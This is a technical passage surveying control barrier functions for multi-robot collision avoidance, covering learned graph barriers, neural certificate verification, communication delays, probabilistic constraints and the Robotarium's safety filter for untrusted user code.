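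In the GCBF+ tests, the safety rate is the share of robots that never collide during a run of 4,096 steps, or about two minutes. This is stricter than the time average Qin and colleagues used, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues trained three policies for each robot model, each with 8 robots and 8 obstacles, and tested each policy from 32 random starts.

In the first set of tests, the area stayed the same while the number of robots rose from 8 to 1,024. GCBF+ kept the safety rate above 80% with more than 1,000 robots. At 80%, about 200 of 1,024 robots would collide at least once. The simulated robots kept moving after a collision, so the tests don't measure how a crash would affect the rest of the team.

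A second set of tests added as many as 128 obstacles. With 1,024 robots, more than 98% reached their goals without a collision. But these robots had much more room. In two dimensions, there was one robot per square unit, compared with 16 in the densest test of the same robot model without obstacles.

Hand-written certificates may be safer than this comparison suggests. For robots commanded by acceleration, Zhang and colleagues also tested the 2017 barrier based on braking distance, with full braking whenever a robot's QP had no solution. Its safety rate was close to 100%, but few robots reached their goals because they braked so often. For these robots, the learned policy's main advantage was that more of them reached their goals.

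With GCBF+, the share of robots that reached their goals also fell as the area became more crowded. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deadlocks, which the nominal controller can't resolve. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards, brought nearly all robots to their goals but had many more collisions.

The physical tests used Crazyflie drones. Up to eight drones arranged in a circle swapped places with the drones opposite. Six drones repeated the swap 32 times without a collision, then eight times successfully among large fixed obstacles. In other tests, a person moved an obstacle among the drones, and four drones landed on moving ground robots. If the trials were independent, 32 swaps without a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 9% per swap.

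A single laptop computed the commands for all the drones 50 times a second. The drones had no laser range finders, so the laptop also simulated their obstacle measurements from their known positions. The flights therefore tested the learned policy on real drones, but not with independent onboard sensing and computation.

### Results from 2025

Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, retested the earlier methods on simulated quadrotors. They trained the networks with 8 quadrotors and tested them with up to 512 in a cube with sides of 4 units and no obstacles. The table gives the share of quadrotors that never collided:

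| Quadrotors | GCBF | GCBF+ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 64 | 87.7% | 96.5% |
| 128 | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| 256 | 52.1% | 88.8% |
| 512 | 31.6% | 77.8% |

In their own method, Bousias and colleagues describe each neighbor relative to the robot's position and heading, so shifting the whole scene or turning it about the vertical axis leaves the barrier value unchanged. An ordinary network has to learn from examples that two quadrotors meeting head-on are in the same danger whether they fly north and south or east and west. With 512 quadrotors, the method raised the safety rate to about 90% and cut collisions from 1.5 to 0.5 per quadrotor. It did not remove the deadlocks, and fewer quadrotors reached their goals as the surroundings became more cluttered, with or without the built-in symmetry.

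GCBF+ also needs a nominal controller and a model of how the robots move. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements. Its method learns from a discrete-time simulator without access to the simulator's equations. For any fixed policy, let V be the largest safety violation that will occur from now on, with negative values if the robots stay safe. V covers only the future, so it can't rise as time passes under that policy. Therefore h = −V never decreases and satisfies the barrier condition.

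The networks estimate V from simulated runs, so the estimate may be wrong. Training improves the policy's task performance at states where the estimated barrier condition holds, and reduces the violation where it does not. On seven simulated tasks with three robots each, the safety rate was close to 100%, and it remained high on one task with five and seven robots. These teams are much smaller than those in the GCBF+ tests. When the researchers replaced the learned barrier with a hand-made one on one of the tasks, the safety rate fell by about 15%. Zhang and colleagues note that the barrier condition is hard to satisfy at every state through learning.

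Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, argue that GCBF+ filters commands only one step ahead, so robots can come too close to each other or to obstacles, and then get stuck or even collide. They replace the nominal controller with a learned estimate of the total future cost of reaching the goal. The policy follows this estimate when the barrier condition allows it, and otherwise changes the command just enough to satisfy the condition. They report that policies trained with eight robots work for hundreds and even thousands, and they flew eight Crazyflies among fixed and moving obstacles. In their derivation, however, the future cost depends only on the robot's own distance from its goal, so it doesn't account for neighbors that may block the way.

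### Verifying a trained network

To prove that a trained network is a valid barrier, software has to check the barrier conditions at every state in a region, not just at sampled states. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into pieces and is linear within each one. A verifier can check the pieces one at a time, but their number can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

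The network also has no well-defined slope where two regions meet, so the usual calculation of dh/dt fails there. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) addresses this case. It identifies the most computationally demanding step of an earlier exact method as listing all the ways regions can meet along the edge of the safe set. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead calculates upper and lower limits on a network's output over a whole block of states. If the lower limit of dh/dt + κ(h) is at least zero, the condition holds throughout the block. Otherwise, the verifier can divide the block and try again.

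Graph barriers are especially hard to verify. The GCBF+ barrier has 1,280 hidden units for each neighbor and another 512 for the final step, and its weighting formula is not linear even within a region. Zhang and colleagues call formal verification of their networks "difficult, if not impossible".

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, verified networks for small groups of vehicles. Each vehicle has a barrier function and a Lyapunov function. The Lyapunov function falls toward zero as the vehicle approaches its goal, which shows that the vehicle will reach it. After each round of training, a verifier called Marabou searches for states that violate the conditions. The method adds these counterexamples, and 20 slightly altered copies of each, to the training data and resumes training. The loop repeats until the verifier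 finds no more violations. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes the same kind of loop but focuses on repairing certificates at deployment.

Zhou and colleagues timed the training and verification of controllers for a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another. Only two numbers describe each vehicle's state, its speed and the gap in front of it:

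| Following vehicles | From scratch | Reusing the certificate for three vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 6 | 2 hours | not reported |
| 30 | timed out | 37 minutes |
| 300 | timed out | 37 minutes |

The largest platoon verified from scratch therefore had six following vehicles. Zhou and colleagues also simulated four robots moving in formation past three obstacles, but they have not tested the method on physical robots.

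The verifier uses a discrete-time neural model of the vehicles' motion. To extend the result to continuous motion, Zhou and colleagues tighten the conditions by a margin for the time step and the model's error. For the model's error, they use the largest value found on a grid of test points. The error could be larger between those points, and the margin does not allow for this.

The reuse of certificates for larger platoons also has a gap. The idea is that a vehicle responds only to the vehicles near it, so a long platoon repeats the situations in a short one. But the published theorem requires a one-to-one map from the vehicles of the new platoon to those of the verified one, with matching dynamics and neighborhoods. Thirty vehicles can't map one-to-one to three, so the theorem as written covers only platoons of the same size as the verified one or smaller. A proof for 30 or 300 vehicles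 would have to show that every vehicle's surroundings match a case the verifier has already checked.

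## Limited sensing, delay and uncertain positions

The safety theorems so far, for both hand-written and learned barriers, assume that each robot has its neighbors' exact current states. Real sensors have a limited range, messages arrive late, and every measurement contains some error. Any of these faults can make a robot's estimate of h too high, so that it enforces a weaker constraint than the true one. Designers usually add a margin by working out how large the error can be and having the robot act as if the worst error had occurred.

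### Sensors with a short range

Wang and colleagues give a neighborhood radius beyond which a robot can ignore its teammates. In the earlier example, with γ = 4 and speed and acceleration limits of 1 m/s and 1 m/s², this radius was 2.75 m. If the robots' sensors reach only 2 m, the designer can reduce the radius to 2 m by lowering the speed limit to 0.72 m/s and keeping γ, or by raising γ to about 44 and keeping the speed limit.

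Raising γ doesn't reduce the robots' speed, but it makes them brake later and harder. With 1 m to spare, the filter starts to require braking at 1.31 m/s when γ is 4 and at 1.66 m/s when γ is 44. If the robots underestimate their closing speed by 0.4 m/s, the filter with γ at 44 requires no braking even at the safe limit of 2 m/s. A high γ therefore needs better measurements. With sensors that reach only 1.2 m, the speed limit has to be below 0.84 m/s whatever γ is.

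Communication range matters in the same way when robots learn each other's states from messages. *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies* (2026) constrains only pairs of robots within communication range. For robots with inertia, this is safe only if that range is at least the neighborhood radius.

### Hidden neighbors

A wall can hide a robot that is well within sensing range. Suppose two robots round a bend in a corridor and first detect each other 1 m apart, closing at 2 m/s. With 0.5 m left for braking, the highest safe closing speed is 1.41 m/s, so the pair is already outside the safe set even though neither robot has violated a constraint. To prevent this, both would have to drive at no more than 0.7 m/s wherever a neighbor could appear 1 m ahead.

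Detection can also be one-sided, for example when one robot's camera faces a second robot whose camera points elsewhere. Only the first robot then does its share of the avoidance, as in the earlier example where one robot of a pair failed to brake.

*Robust Trajectory Generation and Control for Quadrotor Motion Planning* (2025) uses barrier functions to move robots so that their neighbors stay in a camera's field of view, without communication. When a robot can't track all its neighbors at once, the method tolerates a temporary loss and steers to regain contact, but until then the robot has no current measurement of the missing neighbor.

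*Decentralized Multi-Robot Line-of-Sight Connectivity Maintenance under Uncertainty* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) deals with walls that block radio signals. For each link it preserves, the method draws an ellipsoid around the two robots' likely positions and the line between them, and keeps it clear of obstacles. It preserves only enough links to keep the team and its subgroups connected, choosing those that interfere least with the robots' tasks. Robots without a direct link can still exchange states through others, but each relay adds delay.

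### Old messages

A message describes where a neighbor was when it sent the message. If the neighbor moves at up to 1 m/s and the message is 0.2 s old, its position may be off by 0.2 m. If the message also contains the velocity, the receiver can extrapolate, and only the neighbor's acceleration since then is unknown. The table gives the largest possible errors for a neighbor with limits of 1 m/s and 1 m/s²:

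| Age of message (s) | Position error, message with position only (m) | Position error, message with velocity too (m) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

For short delays, the velocity error then does more harm than the position error. Suppose two robots have 1 m to spare and are closing at 1.5 m/s. With γ = 1, they must together brake at 1.375 m/s². Both have been accelerating toward each other at 1 m/s², and each is using a message from the other that is 0.2 s old. Each robot therefore estimates the closing speed at 1.3 m/s, and together they brake at only 0.91 m/s².

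*Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Book and Bradley, 2026) builds the growing error in a neighbor's estimated position into the barrier. A robot extrapolates its neighbor's last message at constant velocity and draws a sphere around the predicted position. The sphere's radius is ½·a·τ², where a is the neighbor's acceleration limit and τ is the age of the message, so the neighbor must be somewhere inside. The barrier keeps the robot at least the minimum distance outside the sphere, and therefore at least that far from the neighbor. A new message shrinks the sphere to a point. Neither robot relies on the other to brake, because the sphere accounts for any acceleration within the limit.

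The proof assumes that the QP always has a solution and that the barrier's condition on closing speed still holds each time a message arrives. The second assumption can fail if the neighbor has been accelerating toward the robot, because the estimated closing speed then jumps when the message arrives.

The first assumption limits how long a robot can go without transmitting. With the acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s² in Book and Bradley's simulations, the sphere's radius is 3 cm 0.2 s after the last transmission, 0.75 m after 1 s and 18.75 m after 5 s. A robot therefore sends its state when it calculates that a neighbor will soon need it. It computes a risk score that rises with the size of its own sphere, with proximity and with closing speed, and transmits when the score reaches 0.4 or 5 s have passed. For two robots 3 m apart that are not approaching each other, the score reaches 0.4 after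 about 1.2 s. At 1 m apart, they transmit at every step.

Book and Bradley simulated teams of 8, 12 and 16 robots pursuing moving targets, with 100 trials for each size. No pursuers collided, and they sent 77.5% fewer messages than with fixed schedules or with updates triggered by a change in the sender's own state. Sending once a second also prevented every collision, so the tests show no gain in safety over that schedule. The simulated network was ideal. If a message got lost on a real network, the receiver's sphere would correctly keep growing, but the sender would act as if the sphere had shrunk and might wait too long before transmitting again.

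*Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* (Ballotta and Talak, 2024) uses a learned predictor instead of a worst-case sphere. Each message contains the sender's state, its previous command and the time of sending. A neural network uses this information to estimate the sender's current state, and a learned graph controller of the type described earlier uses the estimate. Ballotta and Talak alternated between training the predictor and the controller because training both at once failed.

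In Ballotta and Talak's simulations, delays were random and grew with the number of robots in range. At the medium delay setting, a robot with four others in range had an average delay of two steps, or 0.06 s. They trained the networks with 10 robots and ran 100 trials for each test, counting a trial as safe only if no robots collided. When messages arrived instantly, velocity-controlled robots had no collisions, even with 20 of them in the same area. With delays, a controller that ignored them was much less safe, and the predictor restored much of the lost safety. Adding robots made the delays longer than those in training, and safety fell again at the medium and long settings.

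The predictor gives a single estimate with no bound on its error, and Ballotta and Talak did not formally verify the learned barrier. Their method also discards messages older than a certain age, so if a neighbor's messages stop arriving, the robot eventually drops that neighbor from its calculation. In Book and Bradley's method, the robot instead keeps a greater distance when messages stop.

A team can tolerate more delay when its robots have more time to react. Zhong and colleagues simulated 150 drones with delays of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. In two of three scenarios, the success rate fell only from about 96% to just over 92% as the delay rose. In the third, the drones flew directly at each other and had less time to react, and long delays lowered the success rate noticeably more.

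*Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) presents a method in which robots exchange no messages. All robots follow rules that the designer fixes in advance, much like traffic rules. Each robot always has a contingency trajectory, and a plane midway between each pair of robots separates the two. Schildbach proves that a safe plan always remains available and demonstrates the method in two numerical examples. The method avoids communication delays and lost messages, but the robots still have to observe each other's positions.

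### Between one command and the next

Even with perfect information, holding each command until the next update can break the guarantee. Suppose two velocity-controlled robots are 0.6 m apart with a minimum distance of 0.5 m, and γ is 10. The barrier condition allows them to close at up to 0.92 m/s. If they hold that speed for 0.2 s, they end up 0.42 m apart. Their commands satisfied the constraint when they were computed, but the robots kept the same speed while the allowed closing speed fell as they approached each other.

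For such robots, a smaller γ is enough to solve the problem. While both hold their velocities, dh/dt cannot decrease, so after time t the barrier value is at least h₀(1 − γt), where h₀ is its value at the start. It stays nonnegative throughout the interval T if γT ≤ 1. With T = 0.2 s, γ can be at most 5, and the two robots may approach each other at 0.46 m/s, which leaves them 0.508 m apart at the end of the interval.

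For robots commanded by acceleration, dh/dt can also fall during the interval. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a term to allow for this. With h positive in the safe set, their condition is

dh/dt ≥ −(g/T)·h + ½Tη

Here g is a constant between 0 and 1, and η is the fastest rate at which dh/dt can fall during the interval. After a time t, h has changed by at least t·dh/dt − ½ηt². Substituting the condition gives

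h(t) ≥ (1 − gt/T)·h₀ + ½ηt(T − t)

Neither term is negative between t = 0 and t = T, so the system stays safe throughout the interval.

Breeden and colleagues call the added term the controller margin. They also define a physical margin, the value of h below which the condition no longer lets h decrease. With g = 1, the physical margin is ½ηT². For two robots heading straight at each other, let h be the distance they would have to spare after full braking. If each can accelerate at 1 m/s², then η is 4 m/s², and the physical margin is 8 cm for an interval of 0.2 s and 2 cm for 0.1 s. The theorem doesn't apply to the square-root form of the braking barrier at the minimum distance, because the barrier's slope becomes infinite there and η has no finite value.

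The margin can also make the QP infeasible. Within the last 8 cm, the condition requires h to increase, but full braking only keeps h constant while the robots are still approaching each other. The controller therefore needs a fallback rule, such as continuing to brake.

In earlier methods, the physical margin shrinks only in proportion to the interval T, so halving T halves the margin instead of quartering it. Breeden and colleagues also prove that their controller margin is at most half that of an improved version of the earlier approach. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, their methods completed tasks that an earlier method could not.

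*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) directly limits the change in h from one update to the next and adds a small buffer for the time between updates. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) covers teams in which every robot holds its command between updates, but all the robots update at the same time. Robots with separate clocks may change their commands during each other's intervals.

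### Chance constraints

Measurement errors are random, and the largest possible error may be rare. A chance constraint takes advantage of this by requiring safety only with a chosen probability σ. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2019), in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates*, require this of every pair:

Pr(h ≥ 0) ≥ σ

A QP can't use this condition directly, because it concerns unknown positions, and the QP needs a linear constraint on commands. Luo and colleagues first replace it with the requirement that the barrier condition hold with probability σ. For two velocity-controlled robots on a line, with true separation x, minimum distance R and closing speed c, the barrier condition is

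2xc ≤ γ(x² − R²)

The allowed closing speed rises with x. It is therefore enough to check the condition at a separation e that the true one exceeds with probability σ. The distribution of the measurement errors determines e, which is a plain number once the robots have measured their positions:

2ec ≤ γ(e² − R²)

This constraint is linear in the commands. For example, suppose the robots measure a separation of 1.0 m, and each robot's position may be off by up to 0.1 m in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The true separation is then between 0.8 and 1.2 m. With R = 0.5 m and γ = 1, the limits are:

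| Requirement | Separation used, e (m) | Highest closing speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the error | 1.000 | 0.375 |
| 90% probability | 0.889 | 0.304 |
| 99% probability | 0.828 | 0.263 |
| Worst case | 0.800 | 0.244 |

In two or three dimensions, Luo and colleagues find such a value along each axis, using zero where the robots might overlap on that axis, and add up the resulting constraints. The sum contains R² once per axis, so in a plane it keeps robots at least √2 times the minimum distance apart even without measurement errors. Contrary to what Luo and colleagues say, the constraint without those errors reduces to the ordinary certificate only on a line. The method assumes the largest possible disturbances to the motion, such as wind, so the chosen probability makes the constraint less strict only for position errors.

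For decentralized use, the robots split the constraint according to their responsibility shares, as before. If a robot's QP has no solution, the robot slows to a stop, which may cause a deadlock.

In a simulation, six wheeled robots with a top speed of 0.1 m/s swapped places despite noisy position measurements and disturbances of up to 0.07 m/s. Two robots collided under the ordinary certificates, which treated the measurements as exact. No robots collided under the probabilistic certificates with σ = 0.9. In another simulation, two of seven robots ignored the others, and one of the remaining five took a long detour to avoid them.

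Luo and colleagues then ran 50 random trials of the decentralized version with different numbers of robots, again without collisions. In a realistic flight simulator, 11 drones formed four letters in turn with position errors of up to 0.2 m. The drones stayed safely apart, and each one's computation took less than 2 milliseconds. A 90% requirement would permit some collisions, so the absence of collisions suggests that the constraint is stricter than the nominal 90%. None of the tests used physical robots.

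### Probabilities and worst-case bounds

Setting σ to 1 turns the chance constraint into a worst-case bound. In the table, going from 99% to the worst case lowers the speed by only 0.019 m/s, because the errors have a firm limit. Many sensor errors follow a Gaussian distribution, which has no limit and hence no worst case. Yang and colleagues use probabilistic certificates with such errors. If each position in the example had a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the separation to use would be 0.67 m for 99% and 0.56 m for 99.9%. At a high enough σ, this separation would fall below the minimum distance, and the robots would have to back away from each other.

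A worst-case error bound protects all pairs at all times if the errors never exceed it. Collision probabilities for each pair at each moment have to be combined to find the overall risk, which grows quickly with the number of pairs and moments even when each probability is small.

If each of the 45 pairs among ten robots is safe with a probability of 99%, the chance that at least one pair is unsafe could be as high as 45 × 1% = 45%. This calculation, called the union bound, guarantees only a 55% probability that the whole team is safe at one instant. The true probability may be much higher, since pairs that are far apart carry almost no risk. To guarantee 99% for the team with the union bound, each pair would need about 99.98%. If the two robots in a pair measure their separation independently, both measurements must be good enough, so the pair's guarantee may drop from 99% to 98%.

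Luo and colleagues calculate that if a pair of robots is safe at each step with a probability of at least σ, it stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least σⁿ. With σ = 0.99, this bound falls to 13% after 10 seconds at 20 steps per second. They assume "for practical purposes" that the risks at different steps are independent. But real errors often persist, so a positioning system that is off by 20 cm now will probably still be off by about as much a twentieth of a second later. The union bound doesn't assume independence, but to keep ten robots safe for 200 steps with a probability of 99%, it requires each pair's probability of failure at each step to be no more than about one in 900,000.

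A stochastic barrier function bounds the risk over a whole run without multiplying the risks of single steps. It uses the same basic idea as the extension of barrier certificates to random systems mentioned earlier. Let B be a nonnegative risk score that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the robots choose commands that keep the expected rate of increase of B at or below β, the probability of failure within time T is at most B₀ + βT, where B₀ is the initial score. For example, with B₀ = 0.01 and β = 0.0005 per second, the risk over one minute is at most 4%.

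*A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) applies this theorem to teams of robots. Each robot's equations of motion add a separate term to the expected rate, but the bound covers the whole team. The randomness is in the robots' motion, and the condition uses their true state, so measurement errors need a separate allowance.

### Limiting the density of a team

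Niu and Notomista (2025), in *Safe Decentralized Density Control of Multi-Robot Systems using PDE-Constrained Optimization*, describe each robot by a cloud of probability around its measured position. The cloud moves with the robot's command and spreads because of motion noise. The robots try to match the sum of their clouds to a target distribution, for instance over an area they should monitor, while a barrier function keeps the density in a danger area low:

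h = ε − ∫ρ²

Here ρ is the team's density, and ε is the limit on the integral of ρ² over the danger area. Because the density is squared, ε doesn't directly give the probability that a robot enters the area.

Each robot senses only the positions of neighbors within a detection radius. A robot and its neighbors get a share of ε proportional to their number, so a robot may go closer to the danger area when its neighbors are far from it. The robot plans for every neighbor to make the most dangerous move available. If it can't compensate for all these moves, it relaxes its own constraint just enough to make its QP feasible.

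The local constraints protect the whole team only under a further condition on the robots beyond the detection radius. According to Niu and Notomista, the constraints are sufficient if neighbors are on average closer to the danger area than robots out of range. A robot can't check this during operation because it has no information about robots out of range, so designers have to test the condition in simulation beforehand or in recorded data afterward.

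Niu and Notomista first simulated 15 robots without noise, then flew four quadcopters in a cage 3 m wide with a circular danger area of radius 0.4 m. Each quadcopter computed its own commands from the positions of neighbors within 1 m. Turbulence from the other quadcopters shook them and made it harder for their cameras to determine their positions, but the density in the danger area stayed below the limit. A separate routine, not the barrier function, prevented collisions between quadcopters by stopping them when they came too close. Two quadcopters blocked each other near the danger area until turbulence pushed one onto a different path.

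## The Robotarium and untrusted user code

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the robots' nominal controllers themselves. The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, instead runs controllers that strangers upload over the internet. It runs each user's program on a team of small wheeled robots and returns the measurements and a video. The program may contain mistakes or be written to make robots collide, and the operators usually don't know what it is meant to do.

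Magnus Egerstedt, one of the developers of safety barrier certificates, started the Robotarium to give more people access to real robot teams. In the talk *Robotarium* (2020), he said that only a handful of laboratories could afford to build and maintain such teams, and that even in his own busy laboratory the robots moved less than 5% of the time. The project began with a tabletop prototype for up to 20 robots. The full-size laboratory opened in August 2017 with nearly 100 rolling and flying robots. It cost $2.5 million, according to Georgia Tech's *New Robotics Lab Allows Anyone to Control the Machines* (2017).

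The designers wanted the Robotarium to run around the clock with little supervision. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (Pickem, Wang and colleagues, 2016) argued that in continuous operation even a small probability of collision becomes a near certainty. *Automation of a Remotely Accessible, Multi-Robot Testbed* (Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2021) reported that users submitted 3,402 experiments in one later year. If each experiment had an independent 0.1% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision that year would be 97%.

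A teaching laboratory can prevent damage by letting students adjust only a few settings. Egerstedt rejected this for research because the most valuable experiments are often ones the operators couldn't have imagined. Standard avoidance methods didn't suit the Robotarium either. Many of them push robots apart with a force that grows steeply at short range, which keeps a dense team from packing together. Others require knowing where each robot is going, whereas a barrier filter needs only the command the user's program has just produced.

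### From submission to experiment

People who want to use the Robotarium apply through its website, and in the 2016 design the staff screened applicants by hand. Users test their code in a simulator on their own computers and then submit it. The Robotarium simulates the code again to check for errors and collisions, then queues it.

When its turn comes, the code runs on the Robotarium's server. The server sends velocity commands to the robots over Wi-Fi, and an overhead tracking system measures their positions. Users can't steer the robots in real time. After the experiment, the robots drive back to their chargers.

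The barrier filter is on by default, but in the 2016 design users could switch it off if their code got a high enough safety score in simulation. The first version of the score ranged from 1, for code that caused no collisions, to 0, for the worst possible run, in which every robot collides at every time step while trying to drive at full speed straight into whatever it touches. Users whose code scored too low could improve the code or leave the filter on.

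Because the worst case is so extreme, code can score close to 1 and still do damage. If the score falls in proportion to the number, duration and speed of the collisions, it is 0.999 for a run in which 2 of 20 robots push against each other at full speed for 1% of the time. The 2016 paper doesn't give the threshold for switching off the filter.

Pickem and colleagues revised the score later that year. The new version averages over 50 simulations with random errors in the robots' motion, their starting positions and the camera's measurements. It adds up the kinetic energy D that the robots lose while in contact and compares it with a limit Dmax:

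S = 1 − D/Dmax

Code without collisions still scores 1, but the score is now negative if the damage exceeds the limit. Each robot also gets its own score with its own limit. Users could switch off the filter if all these scores were positive, so the test tolerated minor collisions. For example, a 60-gram robot that drives into a wall at 0.1 m/s and stops loses 300 microjoules. (The paper gives 9.9 microjoules, apparently because it also multiplies by the 0.033-second time step.) If the team's limit were 1,000 microjoules and each robot's limit 400, code that made three robots each crash once in this way would pass with a team score of 0.1.

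A simulation can't show what code will do on the real robots if the code behaves differently there, by accident or by design. The filter avoids this problem because it checks every command just before the robots carry it out. In 2020 the filter was still on unless users convinced the team, in simulation or by email, that their code was safe. Egerstedt didn't say how many users had done so.

### Pairs, walls and wheels

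The server solves one QP for the whole team. Pickem and colleagues first reported about 20 updates per second and later more than 30. At 20 updates per second, two robots driving toward each other, each at its top speed of 0.1 m/s, get 1 cm closer between updates.

Each pair of robots has the distance-based constraint described earlier for velocity-controlled robots. The walls add two constraints for each robot, one for each direction of the rectangular arena. Let x be a robot's position along the arena, v its velocity in that direction, and L and R the left and right bounds. The barrier function is

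h = (R − x)(x − L)

It is positive between the bounds and zero at either one. Its rate of change is (L + R − 2x)v, so the barrier condition with κ(h) = γh becomes

(2x − L − R)v ≤ γh

In the middle of the arena, the left side of the wall constraint is zero, so the constraint allows any speed. In the prototype arena, which was 1.3 m long, a robot with γ = 1 could approach the right bound at up to 0.11 m/s from 10 cm away, 0.052 m/s from 5 cm and 0.010 m/s from 1 cm. Because x is the position of the robot's center, the bounds must lie at least half a robot's width inside the physical walls. A team of 20 robots has 190 pair constraints and 40 wall constraints. Stopping satisfies both kinds, so the QP always has a solution when the robots are in the safe set.

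These constraints assume that a robot can immediately move in any direction, but the Robotarium's robots have two wheels and can't move sideways. The controller therefore steers a point a short distance l in front of the wheel axle instead of the axle itself. This point swings sideways when the robot turns, so driving and turning together can move it in any direction. If the filter outputs a velocity with a forward part u₁ and a sideways part u₂, the robot drives at u₁ and turns at the rate u₂/l.

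*Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019) places the controlled point l = 3 cm ahead of the axle. To move that point sideways at 0.1 m/s, a robot must turn at 3.3 radians per second (about 190° per second). The robot's wheels are near its back, so the point is at the robot's center, and the filter can treat the robot as a disc around it. If the axle ran through the center, two robots' centers could be up to 2l closer together than their controlled points, and the minimum distance would have to be larger by that amount.

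The conversion's accuracy depends on how closely the robots follow commands. When Pickem and colleagues compared the prototype's robots with the ideal model, the robots moved at 81% to 86% of the commanded speed but turned at only 46% of the commanded rate. Suppose the filter lets a robot keep driving forward because it is also turning away from its neighbor. If it turns more slowly than commanded, the two robots may approach each other faster than the barrier condition allows. After the researchers added the measured factors to the simulator, the simulated and real paths differed by 5 mm on average in a test where a robot followed a series of waypoints.

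### Untrusted code and unfiltered robots

Pickem and colleagues state that the Robotarium is safe even with malicious users. The safety proof supports this in one respect, because it assumes nothing about the nominal command and so applies equally to malicious and careful users' programs.

The proof assumes that every robot obeys its constraints. Among robots with different owners, each owner would have to ensure this. At the Robotarium, the operator ensures it for all of them. Users' code plans the motion, but a central server computes each robot's final command using a filter that users don't control. The server also has every robot's measured position, so no robot has to detect its neighbors or rely on their messages.

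This arrangement fails if a robot is outside the filter's control. In the earlier head-on example, the central filter slowed both robots from 0.3 to 0.1875 m/s, so they closed at the permitted 0.375 m/s. If one robot doesn't follow the filter's commands and keeps driving at 0.3 m/s, they close at 0.4875 m/s. When they reach the minimum distance, the filter commands both to stop, but that robot keeps driving and hits the other. The Robotarium's record with malicious code is therefore not evidence that filtered robots are safe among robots without the filter.

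In a University of Illinois experiment, an algorithm was supposed to bring five cooperating robots together while a sixth, "malicious" robot tried to prevent it. The five succeeded. The algorithm had no collision avoidance, so the experiment relied on the Robotarium's filter. The filter also applied to the malicious robot, which could therefore disrupt the meeting but not ram the others.

The filter also protects only against dangerous motion commands. An attacker who could change the filter or falsify the measured positions could still cause collisions. The operators therefore also need ordinary computer security to keep users' code away from the filter, although a poster by the Robotarium team presents barrier certificates as the answer to threats from open access. Egerstedt mentioned "multiple cyber attacks" on the Robotarium but did not give their results.

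### Collisions and failures in operation

The prototype revealed several hazards before the public opening. THE Journal's *New Facility Enables Remote Users to Control Robot Swarms* (2017) mentions deliberately programmed collisions and whole swarms flying toward the ceiling. Robots competing for a charger could also short its contacts and cause sparks, so the team made the chargers wireless. According to Egerstedt, many robots broke soon after the opening, and quadrotors often fell out of the air.

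About 1,200 people had registered to use the Robotarium by 2020. Roughly 40% of them had never run an experiment, partly because many used only the simulator and some worked in groups where one person submitted the code. Outside researchers had published more than 100 papers with experiments from the Robotarium.

The filter did not prevent every collision. Emam and colleagues report that wheels slipped and commands got lost on the wireless network, so the robots didn't always move as the filter specified. When robots collided, an operator had to mark the experiment for another run.

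Emam and colleagues added a margin for errors of up to 5 radians per second in each wheel's speed, a fifth of its maximum. If both wheels are off in the same direction, the robot drives up to 8 cm/s too fast or too slowly. If they are off in opposite directions, it turns at an unwanted 1.5 radians per second, which moves the controlled point sideways at 4.6 cm/s. Because the barrier condition is linear in these errors, the filter can cover the whole range by checking the four combinations of extreme values.

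They tested the new filter with 22 robots that repeatedly crossed from one side of a circle to the other. With the old filter, at least one pair of robots was closer than the minimum distance for a total of 138 seconds, mostly when the robots crowded together in the center. With the new filter, the total was zero. The average time to solve the QP rose only from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds. The text omits the length of each series of runs, so the 138 seconds can't be converted into a collision rate.

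However, the published formula applies the same wheel errors to both robots of a pair, and for some combinations of headings the two effects cancel, which removes the margin. Real robots can slip independently, so the filter should assume the worst case for each robot separately.

Wilson and colleagues report that 0.76% of the 3,402 experiments run over a year failed and needed a person to intervene. That is about 26 experiments, or one every two weeks. The figure includes every kind of failure, not only collisions, and it may leave out collisions that the robots recovered from by themselves.

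*GTernal* (Kim, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer robot for the Robotarium. Ten of these robots ran 453 experiments in three days, including 211 that users had submitted. People had to intervene six times, always because a robot had failed to charge. Building work had disturbed the tracking cameras, so the robots missed their chargers. One of these failures went unfixed for three hours, and the robot's battery ran down completely.

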